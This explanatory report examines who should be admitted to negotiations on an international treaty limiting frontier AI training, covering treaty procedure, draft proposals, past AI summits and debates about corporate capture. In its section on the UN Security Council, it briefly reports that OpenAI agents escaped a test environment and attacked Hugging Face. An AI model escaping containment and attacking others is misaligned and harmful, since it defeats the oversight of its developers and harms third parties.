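# Who should be admitted to negotiations on an AI treaty: developers, national AI bodies and other non-state actors

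## What does it mean to be admitted to a treaty negotiation?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments have used treaties to cut nuclear arsenals, ban chemical weapons and phase out gases that damage the ozone layer. Since 2023, researchers have proposed treaties that would limit the training of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. States that negotiate such limits must also decide who else may take part, including the companies that train the models, the public institutes that test them, scientists and campaign groups. Admission is permission to take part in a negotiation in a stated role, which can range from observing to voting.

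*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that international proposals of this kind were still at a conceptual or early negotiating stage in April 2026. AI diplomacy has so far produced mostly non-binding commitments. Natorski (2025) found in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that many kinds of participant join those talks, but states keep control of decisions on agenda, negotiation and implementation.

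### What a treaty on frontier training would contain

Most proposals start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The strictest of the detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would report to a new international technical body in advance and give the body's staff supervised access to the training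 code and data. The developer could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be housed in a declared, monitored facility, and each state would file a register of its clusters within 120 days.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a more permissive treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold unless an AI safety institute, a public body that tests models, found the risk unacceptable. The state would then have to make the developer pause. Public evaluators would examine the model's inner workings, private auditors could check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would identify their customers and report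 how much compute each one used. The institutes would set the threshold, which the proposals reviewed in the paper put anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Even before there is a treaty, Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report incidents in which AI causes harm, because they expect evidence of real harm to build support for one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Five include reports on compute use, and four include approval by an authority before training starts. Only two would license developers or users. The drafters therefore largely agree on inspections, but agree much less on whether developers should need prior permission.

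Nearly everything on that list belongs to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, identified the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Three manufacturers make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips. The training code and the records of past runs sit mostly with the developers. Nuclear negotiators could consult weapons laboratories that worked for their own governments, but a diplomat working on an AI treaty will often have to ask a private firm. Some of the questions have no settled answer yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering of compute and cryptographic proof of compliance among the tools that the proposals depend on and that engineers have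 not yet made usable.

### From mandate to ratification

A negotiation begins with a mandate, a decision by states to negotiate on a given subject in a given forum. The UN General Assembly can give one by resolution, or two governments can agree to open talks. Each government then writes instructions for its own delegation. Outsiders have no formal standing at this stage, but they often have a good deal of influence because the subject is still open. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, and settle for limiting compute only because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. The kind of treaty a government asks for will depend on whether it accepts this judgement from its advisers.

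States next adopt rules of procedure. These determine which organisations may attend, which meetings they may enter, when they may speak, whether they may circulate papers and how the conference takes decisions. The rules also cover accreditation, the procedure for approving non-state organisations, which varies widely between forums. "Accreditation" can also mean the approval of delegates' credentials, as it does in a glossary for negotiators on IW:LEARN, a knowledge-sharing network on international waters.

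Credentials are the documents that prove a delegate's authority to represent a state. A delegation usually consists of a head, other accredited representatives, alternates and advisers "as it may require", in the wording of UNEP's *Multilateral Environmental Negotiator's Handbook* (2023). That wording does not limit advisers to civil servants.

Signing a treaty normally takes a stronger document, known as full powers. It comes from the competent authority of a state and names a person to represent that state in negotiating, adopting or authenticating a text, or in committing the state to it. The rules stand in Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty on how states make treaties. A person represents a state by producing full powers, or without them where the practice of the states concerned, or other circumstances, show that they meant to dispense with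 the paper. Some people never need it:

- Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers may perform every act in the making of a treaty.
- Heads of diplomatic missions may adopt a text between their own state and the state that receives them.
- Delegates whom states have accredited to a conference may adopt a text at that conference. Article 7 does not extend this exemption to signing.

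The United Nations' *Procedural Information Letter from the Legal Counsel* (2025) lists what the Secretary-General requires in full powers, the document authorizing a person to sign a treaty: the treaty's title, the signatory's full name and title, the date and place, and the signature of the head of state, head of government or foreign minister.

A company therefore cannot issue full powers. If one of its executives signed a treaty without a state's authority, the signature would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirmed it. But a state could name a company's engineer in its own full powers, since Article 7 refers only to "a person" and does not require public office. The engineer would then commit the state, not the employer.

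Drafting groups write much of a treaty's wording. The full conference, or plenary, hands a difficult article to a smaller group, whose members put disputed words in square brackets and negotiate until they can remove the brackets. Chairs often close these groups to observers. In a negotiation on training limits, one such group would have to decide how large a cluster may remain unmonitored. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. This calculation assumes that the chips run at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format. The limit depends on that speed, and an engineer who trains large models can tell a diplomat whether half is realistic.

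Adoption settles the text of a treaty. Under Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adoption requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing up the treaty. But at an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough (for example, 100 out of 150), unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences prefer consensus, in which case a single determined state can hold out for a change, and a company can do so indirectly by persuading that state.

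A state is bound as soon as it signs if the treaty says so. More often, the government signs subject to ratification, seeks whatever approval its constitution requires, and then deposits a formal instrument that establishes its consent. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a treaty capping AI training runs and then licensed a run far above the cap would struggle to show that it had met this obligation. Ratification also gives groups that were excluded from the negotiations another chance to influence whether a state joins. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and a developer that was not admitted to the negotiations can lobby all of them.

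Influence can continue after the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes, and they would let the head of the technical body change compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, after which it would need the governing council's approval. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the conditions under which states might relax such limits. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to meet those conditions, whatever the intent behind them. The wording of these conditions may matter as much to a developer as the wording of the limits themselves.

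### The ladder of roles

Every conference writes its own rules, so the rights in this table are typical ones. A particular negotiation may grant more or fewer.

| Role | Access to meetings | Right to speak | Influence on wording | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting party | All, apart from small groups by invitation | Yes | Proposes and blocks text | Yes |
| Non-voting participant | Most | Yes | Often proposes text | No |
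| Observer | Open meetings | Often, usually after states | Submits papers; a state must take up the idea | No |
| Adviser in a national delegation | Wherever the delegation takes the adviser | Only for the state, with its permission | Through the delegation | None of their own |
| Invited expert or briefer | The session in question | On the subject of the invitation | Through answers and evidence | No |
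| Outsider whom states only consult | None | Outside the conference | Through comments to a government or the organisers | No |

In nearly all treaty-making, the voting parties are states. Non-voting participants are often organisations that states have set up. An essay published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes the role such organisations played in the final negotiation of the 1986 convention on their own treaties. States can also be non-voting participants. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council would begin with only the United States and China. The council could invite other parties to join its debates and could show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

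An adviser has fewer independent rights than an observer, because an adviser can speak only for the state, and only when the head of delegation agrees. But the adviser may read the delegation's instructions, sit in closed drafting groups and pass the head of delegation a note during the bargaining. A company that wants to change a number in an annex would probably gain more from a place on a friendly delegation than from observer status. An observer, however, can speak publicly in the organisation's own name and disagree with every government in the room.

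The influence of experts and briefers depends on how much the delegates already know. If few delegates can judge a claim about chip utilisation, a half-hour briefing may settle the matter. Consultation is the loosest arrangement, and its influence varies even more. A ministry may file a developer's comments unread or copy them into its negotiating position. The ladder therefore ranks participants by their rights, which correspond only loosely to their influence.

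### Attendance, text and obligation

Arguments about admission often conflate three separate decisions: who may attend, who may shape the text, and whom the treaty binds. An observer can attend every plenary without influencing the treaty if closed groups negotiate the difficult articles, and a developer that does not attend can still supply a figure used in the annex.

States, too, can take part in negotiations without being bound by the treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, and a "party" as one that has consented to be bound by the treaty and for which it is in force. A state may negotiate and never ratify, or miss the negotiations and join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's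 consent. The treaty may still affect such a state. For example, Scher and colleagues propose that parties adopt a presumption against selling AI chips to any country outside the agreement.

Companies have no comparable power to refuse. A treaty binds the states that join it, and those states pass laws that bind the companies in their jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues have written a draft under which each state would promise not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limits, and they cite American precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce issued regulations. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. Manufacturers had to comply whether or not they had taken part in the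 negotiations.

A state that joins a treaty is responsible for carrying it out. Scholefield and colleagues give states the final responsibility for enforcement, including for pausing a company's training run, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. Governments therefore have a practical reason to find out what companies can do before promising it on their behalf. This does not give companies a veto, because the treaty does not legally require their consent. A case for admitting them has to rest on other grounds, such as what they know or the fairness of hearing those who will bear the treaty's burdens.

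A government can take on obligations linked to a treaty without having a vote in the negotiations. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, yet it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, because Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. The chipmaker TSMC could then come under international inspection even if neither it nor the government that regulates it had a vote in the negotiation.

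## Who has been let into AI talks so far, and on what basis?

In most AI talks since 2023, the host government has chosen which companies and campaign groups could attend. The United Nations has tried open registration, and the Council of Europe admitted outsiders as observers but later closed its drafting group to them. There is no record of any forum asking a company to prove that it can train or test a frontier model before letting it in.

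None of these meetings negotiated limits on training, so a treaty conference could adopt different admission rules. As of late November 2026, there is no public sign that states have begun negotiating a binding treaty on frontier training, and the United States, where several leading developers are based, rejects global regulation of AI.

### Summits and their guest lists

The British government chose whom to invite to the first AI Safety Summit, which it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*, in the Canadian publication The Logic, describes an audience of ministers, technology chief executives and civil society representatives. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, told them that they had "the resources and the mandate" to keep humanity safe, though this was not a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Nearly 30 governments agreed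 to set up a scientific network to follow advances in AI. The companies attended as guests and were not parties to that agreement.

At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies promised to assess frontier models for potential harms and to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. *AI safety institutes form network*, also in The Logic, names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Beijing's Zhipu AI among the sixteen. In a separate agreement, eleven governments said that their new AI agencies would share information and research. SecurityWeek described the company pledges as non-binding and noted that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already accepted voluntary safeguards at the White House a year earlier.

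The Seoul list is the closest any summit has come to admitting companies based on their capabilities, since a promise about frontier models means most when it comes from a company that trains them. But companies joined the list by agreeing to sign, and neither report mentions any test of what they could build.

Most signatories of the statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 were again governments. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists more than fifty signatory countries, including China, India, Djibouti and Monaco. The United States, whose companies train many of the most capable models, did not sign, and neither did Britain.

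In June 2026 France, which held the G7 presidency, invited AI executives to the group's summit in Évian. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, in The Next Web, lists guests from well beyond the large American laboratories: Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Salesforce, Meta, Domyn, Sarvam AI and Sakana AI. The article attributes this range to France's wish to present the discussion as global. The companies' home countries suggest a more specific pattern, since every G7 member had at least one firm present: France had Mistral, Canada had Cohere, Germany had Black Forest Labs, Italy had Domyn, Japan had Sakana AI, the United Kingdom had Synthesia, and the United States had several.

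Capability alone is unlikely to explain that list. Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators and Synthesia for video avatars, so neither is an obvious choice for a discussion of general-purpose models. Nationality seems to have counted as well, although France may also have wanted to hear from companies that use or adapt AI in different ways. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the guests had considered a "number of proposals" on governance, and SecurityWeek quotes him as saying, "I think the consensus was we need something."

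The European Union's leaders made a narrower choice when they met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for their first AI summit. They invited Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, to address them. Mistral produces the most advanced models in Europe, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), so the leaders would have heard from the same company if they had selected the most capable European developer. Mistral had also refused to support the calls for a slowdown that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic made earlier in the year. The leaders of 27 countries therefore heard from a developer that wanted Europe to speed up. Nobody expected the informal meeting to take major decisions, but the choice of speaker shows how much discretion organisers have when they admit developers by invitation.

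### The Council of Europe's closed drafting group

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its members worked on the text with the European Union and several non-member states, including the United States and Canada. Companies, academics and civil society groups could attend as observers.

In early 2023, the negotiating committee moved the drafting into a group open only to prospective parties. Observers could still comment on drafts at the committee's plenary meetings, but they could no longer watch governments bargain over the wording. Admission depended on formal status rather than expertise, so even a human rights lawyer who had studied the draft for months had to stay outside.

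Canada signed the convention during the Paris summit of February 2025. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that eleven countries and the European Union had signed by then, and described the convention as common guidelines for states writing AI policy. The convention does not limit how much compute a developer may use.

This is the best procedural precedent for a frontier treaty, because states were drafting obligations for themselves and had to decide who could watch. It is a weaker guide to how much outside expertise a frontier treaty would need. Government lawyers can write much of a convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law from their own experience, but they would rely more on engineers to draft a compute threshold.

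### Registration for the UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. On its registration page, the UN promised a meeting at which "all governments and stakeholders sit at the same table", and opened applications to companies, universities, civil society groups and technical experts as well as to all 193 member states.

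Applicants went through a form of accreditation. Everyone had to upload a passport or national identity document, and each category of participant then needed a further paper:

- A member state sent a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, listing its delegation.
- An intergovernmental organisation sent a nomination letter on its letterhead.
- A company, university or non-governmental organisation also sent a letter on its letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department.

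The organisers reviewed every application and reserved the right to confirm it. They did not admit individuals without a formal link to an organisation, so an independent researcher who had found a serious flaw in a frontier model would have needed an institution to nominate them. Frontier developers and small charities had to supply the same documents, which included a letter showing that an organisation backed the applicant but no evidence of expertise.

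CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the procedure let in more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, academia, the technical community and international bodies. No invitation-only meeting on AI has had a comparable range of governments and outside groups.

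The Dialogue's purpose was to exchange practices and build common approaches, so wide access to it gave participants no role in drafting a treaty. Its main product was a summary by the co-chairs, who could record a disagreement without asking 163 delegations to settle it. States would probably restrict admission more tightly if the same participants were negotiating a binding article. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and its organisers could keep the registration rules whatever states decide about a treaty.

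### Competent persons at the Security Council

The UN Security Council has heard from AI specialists in formal meetings since 2023. Britain convened the first such meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). South Korea followed with an open debate on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* lists UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the briefers. Council members have also held Arria-formula meetings on AI, which are informal and organised by one or more members.

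Outsiders can speak at these meetings under Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which allows the Council to invite UN Secretariat officials, or other people it considers competent, to supply information or give other assistance. The state holding the presidency normally proposes the speakers. Approval can take seconds. In the September 2025 debate, according to the UN transcript, the president proposed a group of invitations, heard no objection and declared the matter decided. If a member objects, the Council can vote on the invitation as a procedural matter, which cannot be vetoed.

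Rule 39 is the only admission rule in these cases that mentions competence. But it leaves the Council to judge who is competent, sets no standard of proof and gives anyone invited no right to return.

France convened the session of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Altman spoke in the chamber. A photograph in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) shows Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, appearing by video. Bengio also briefed the Council. By then he was co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly had set up the year before.

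Delangue's presence suggests that the Council thought experience of an incident could qualify a speaker, as could a record of training frontier models. Hugging Face is best known for hosting models that others have trained, and it had been attacked by OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment. Delangue told the Council how his company had defended itself. He said that it had used a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

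Two days before the session, two sources told Reuters that DeepSeek would brief the Council, The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. One of them said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese firms had been invited to make statements, that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend, and that arrangements could change at the last minute. Afterwards, Arab News reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* that the briefers included executives from three AI companies, which it named as OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore probably did not brief the Council, but there is no record of a refusal or a reason for one.

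The Council had been willing to hear them, so if they did stay away, the problem was attendance. A treaty conference could face the same problem. It can invite a company to explain its training practices, but only the company's own government can require it to do so. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, presented his country's position to the Council, calling for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

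### Companies as signatories of the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée published the same day. According to its preamble, no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. Under its first commitment, policy makers, researchers and developers will together build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

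The signatories were six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. NTV, a Turkish broadcaster, in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), took the list from the Canadian prime minister's office:

- States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
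- Civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names the same states and companies. She adds that Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Some press reports give different numbers because they count attendees rather than signatories. Ten companies signed, but the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, drawing on an Élysée statement, reports that executives from seven companies attended. The leaders of eight countries joined Macron, and five of those countries signed. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone did not. The UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, sent representatives, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the list of participants included no European Union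 official. The declaration remains open, so the number of signatories may grow.

The guest list drew heavily on the G7 meeting in Évian in June. At least seven of the ten corporate signatories had attended it: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral, Sakana AI and Synthesia. ABC Color describes the November meeting in Paris as a continuation of those contacts. A company that had joined one French-hosted discussion thus had a good chance of being invited to the next, whether or not it trained frontier models. Google and Meta had also attended the G7 meeting but are not among the Paris signatories, so an earlier invitation did not guarantee a company's support.

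Each group of signatories accepted duties according to its role. Developers promised to publish the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build mechanisms for shutting them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common repository. But they set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

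In Seoul, sixteen companies signed safety commitments, while eleven governments made a separate agreement. In Paris, companies later signed the same declaration as heads of state and government. That is the highest formal role any of these forums has given companies, and it was possible partly because the declaration is not a treaty.

### Washington, Beijing and the missing mandate

Talks between the United States and China probably matter more to a treaty on frontier training than any summit, and companies have had almost no visible part in them. Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026, the day after the Security Council session, with AI on the agenda alongside trade and security. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Altman attended the dinner afterwards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The dinner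 gave them access to both leaders, which may be more useful than observer status, but it gave them no role in the talks.

The officials have worked on a limited agenda. In September, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, talked about an emergency channel through which each government would alert the other to a serious AI incident. VOA (2026) reported in November that the channel was not yet operational and that communication had so far depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two governments would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. Other planned talks concerned misuse. An incident channel needs officials who can reach each other quickly, but sharing test methods is more technical and could give developers or national AI bodies a reason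 to join later.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

Trump had been blunter at the UN General Assembly in September, saying that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international bodies should share best practices and help countries build their own expertise. The United States thus rejects global regulation, but not all cooperation. It is still talking to China, and a few days before Shenzhen it announced the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore,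 South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten signatories take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings.

These talks could help prepare for treaty negotiations, but they are not treaty negotiations themselves. Neither the incident channel nor any of the declarations gives states a mandate to discuss binding limits on training. Governments sometimes explore agreements in secret, so some may have started without announcing it. Still, the American position makes an early mandate unlikely in any forum that needs US consent. Other states could begin without the United States, but it has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

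### Invitation, accreditation or capability

In most of these cases, the hosts invited the participants. Capability has helped some companies get invited, and the places given to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are hard to explain without it. But hosts judged capability by reputation and also considered other factors, such as nationality (at Évian) and experience of an attack (at the Security Council). The organisers of the Global Dialogue instead used accreditation, which required proof of affiliation and did not take capability into account.

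Companies have also had the highest formal role where the result was least binding. They signed alongside governments in Paris, but they could not enter the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention. There is only one binding treaty to judge from, so this may reflect the Council of Europe's own habits. It also fits governments' interests, because they risk little by letting a company sign a declaration and more by letting it watch them make concessions on a legal obligation.

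The host of a treaty conference could not easily draw up the guest list alone, as France could for one afternoon in Paris. The states at a conference adopt its rules of procedure together, and any of them may ask for a better reason than the host's invitation for admitting one company and not another.

| Forum and date | Who decided on admission | Criterion in practice | Role of companies and other non-state actors |
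|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Britain, as host | Invitation | Guests; governments made the agreement |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain, as hosts | Invitation and willingness to sign | Sixteen companies signed their own voluntary commitments |
| Council of Europe AI convention, drafting group from early 2023 | The negotiating committee | Formal status | Observers in plenary, with no access to the drafting group |
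| G7 summit, Évian, June 2026 | France, as host | Invitation, apparently with regard to nationality | Guests in discussions with leaders |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | The organisers | Accreditation through an organisation's letter | Participants; no treaty text to negotiate |
| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | The Council, which France chaired | Invitation to persons the Council considers competent | Briefers without a vote |
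| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | France, as host | Invitation and willingness to sign | Ten companies and four civil society groups signed with six states |
| EU leaders' meeting, Dublin, 13 November 2026 | The EU side | Invitation | One developer addressed the leaders |
| US–China talks, September to November 2026 | The two governments | Formal status | No reported role in the talks; executives attended a dinner |

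## What changes when AI companies are in the room?

Companies have helped states write treaties that left most of their business intact, and have resisted treaties that threatened it. Chemical manufacturers helped diplomats design inspections for the ban on chemical weapons, while tobacco companies spent years trying to weaken the World Health Organization. A treaty on frontier training could resemble either case. Developers have technical knowledge that negotiators need, but a low compute limit would stop them from building their next models. States would probably do best to question developers closely on technical matters and then set the limits without them.

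### The case for admission

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued for including companies in *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs. They wrote that governments neither understand nor control AI and so cannot govern it alone, while companies hold near-sovereign power over the digital spaces they have built. They would therefore have companies attend international summits and sign any agreement on AI, though without the same rights as states. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection, at the time, so he might have gained a seat at the talks himself.

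Developers' best argument for being admitted is that they know how their past training runs went and which experiments failed, while a public institute mostly sees what a company chooses to show it. Heads of government already seek out this knowledge. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that elected governments must shape the future of AI. Days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," as The Indian Express reported. He was arguing against a global regulator, but a government that accepts his premise and still wants a treaty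 has a reason to ask developers for help.

Companies' control over AI development is a weaker reason to admit them. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe dominate AI development and can operate in several jurisdictions at once. A company might therefore move a training run to a country outside the treaty. A treaty has to reach companies wherever they work, but states can try to achieve that without giving the companies a seat, through their own laws, export controls and pressure on countries that stay outside.

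The third argument is that companies comply more readily with rules they helped write. Such rules are more likely to fit the way engineers work, and a company that has called a requirement feasible will find it harder to claim later that it is impossible. Developers have also asked for rules. Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Hürriyet Daily News reported that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. Neither request includes a fixed limit on training compute. Companies may also comply readily because they wrote easy rules, so high compliance would not settle the argument.

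A little evidence comes from AI governance itself. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, discusses a 2026 review of UNESCO's Business Council for the Ethics of AI, through which companies help with training, policy guidance and standards. The reviewer thought corporate expertise could make ethical norms more technically relevant and speed up their adoption, but also found too little transparency, narrow representation and no binding mechanisms.

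### Capture, conflicts of interest and the missing mandate

Capture happens when those a rule is meant to bind shape it for their own benefit, which they can do without lying. For example, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues depends partly on the assumption that the chips run at half their theoretical speed. If a developer persuaded the drafting group that a quarter was more realistic, the same reasoning would allow 32 chips. Engineers could honestly defend a range of figures, because the speed varies with the model and the software. A company that wanted a looser limit would only need to bring examples from the lower end.

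Companies also have no public mandate, and their directors answer mainly to investors. Altman conceded part of this point at the Security Council when he said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* also quotes him as saying that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else.

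Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the same session that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their first duty, to protect their people. He still wanted governments to work "together with industry", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and urged them to accept the leading companies' offer to let governments see what they were doing. Yoshua Bengio trusted the companies less. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for "true scientific independence from the companies" and said that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, arguing that the race results from their own choices.

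All three therefore thought that companies should not make the main decisions alone, but none said who should take part in negotiating a treaty. Miliband's and Altman's positions would both fit a conference where companies sit as observers. Bengio's demand for independence would be hard to meet if the delegates' main technical advisers worked for developers, though he did not ask for companies to be shut out.

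Several critics believe the companies' warnings are an attempt to set the terms. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, pointed out that the companies were promising to set their own auditing parameters and choose their own evaluators, not asking for more oversight from that body. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, said the talk was wasting political will that could have done some good. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) also includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training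 its most advanced models.

Critics disagree about what the companies want. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline competitors, while the researcher Gary Marcus has dismissed the talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. The compute limit that a company proposes would help to distinguish these motives. A limit just above today's largest models would let the leaders keep their best products and make it harder for anyone to overtake them. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the leaders' next models too, so it would be hard to accuse a company that argued for it of trying to shut out competitors.

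Distrust of companies extends beyond their rivals and well-known critics. In a survey by Ebner and colleagues, experts rated groups on qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information. The private sector came last, averaging 2.54 out of 5, and academics came first with 3.67. Only 17 people answered, few of them from companies, and the scores measure reputation rather than conduct. Past treaties provide better evidence of how companies behave.

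### Chemical manufacturers and trial inspections

A ban on chemical weapons had to cover civilian industry, because manufacturers of pesticides, plastics and dyes use some of the same chemicals as weapons makers. In September 1989, while states were negotiating the ban in Geneva, Australia invited officials and chemical industry representatives from 66 countries to a Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons in Canberra. The industry representatives declared support for a global ban and offered to help governments achieve it. They gained no vote in the treaty negotiations, which remained between states.

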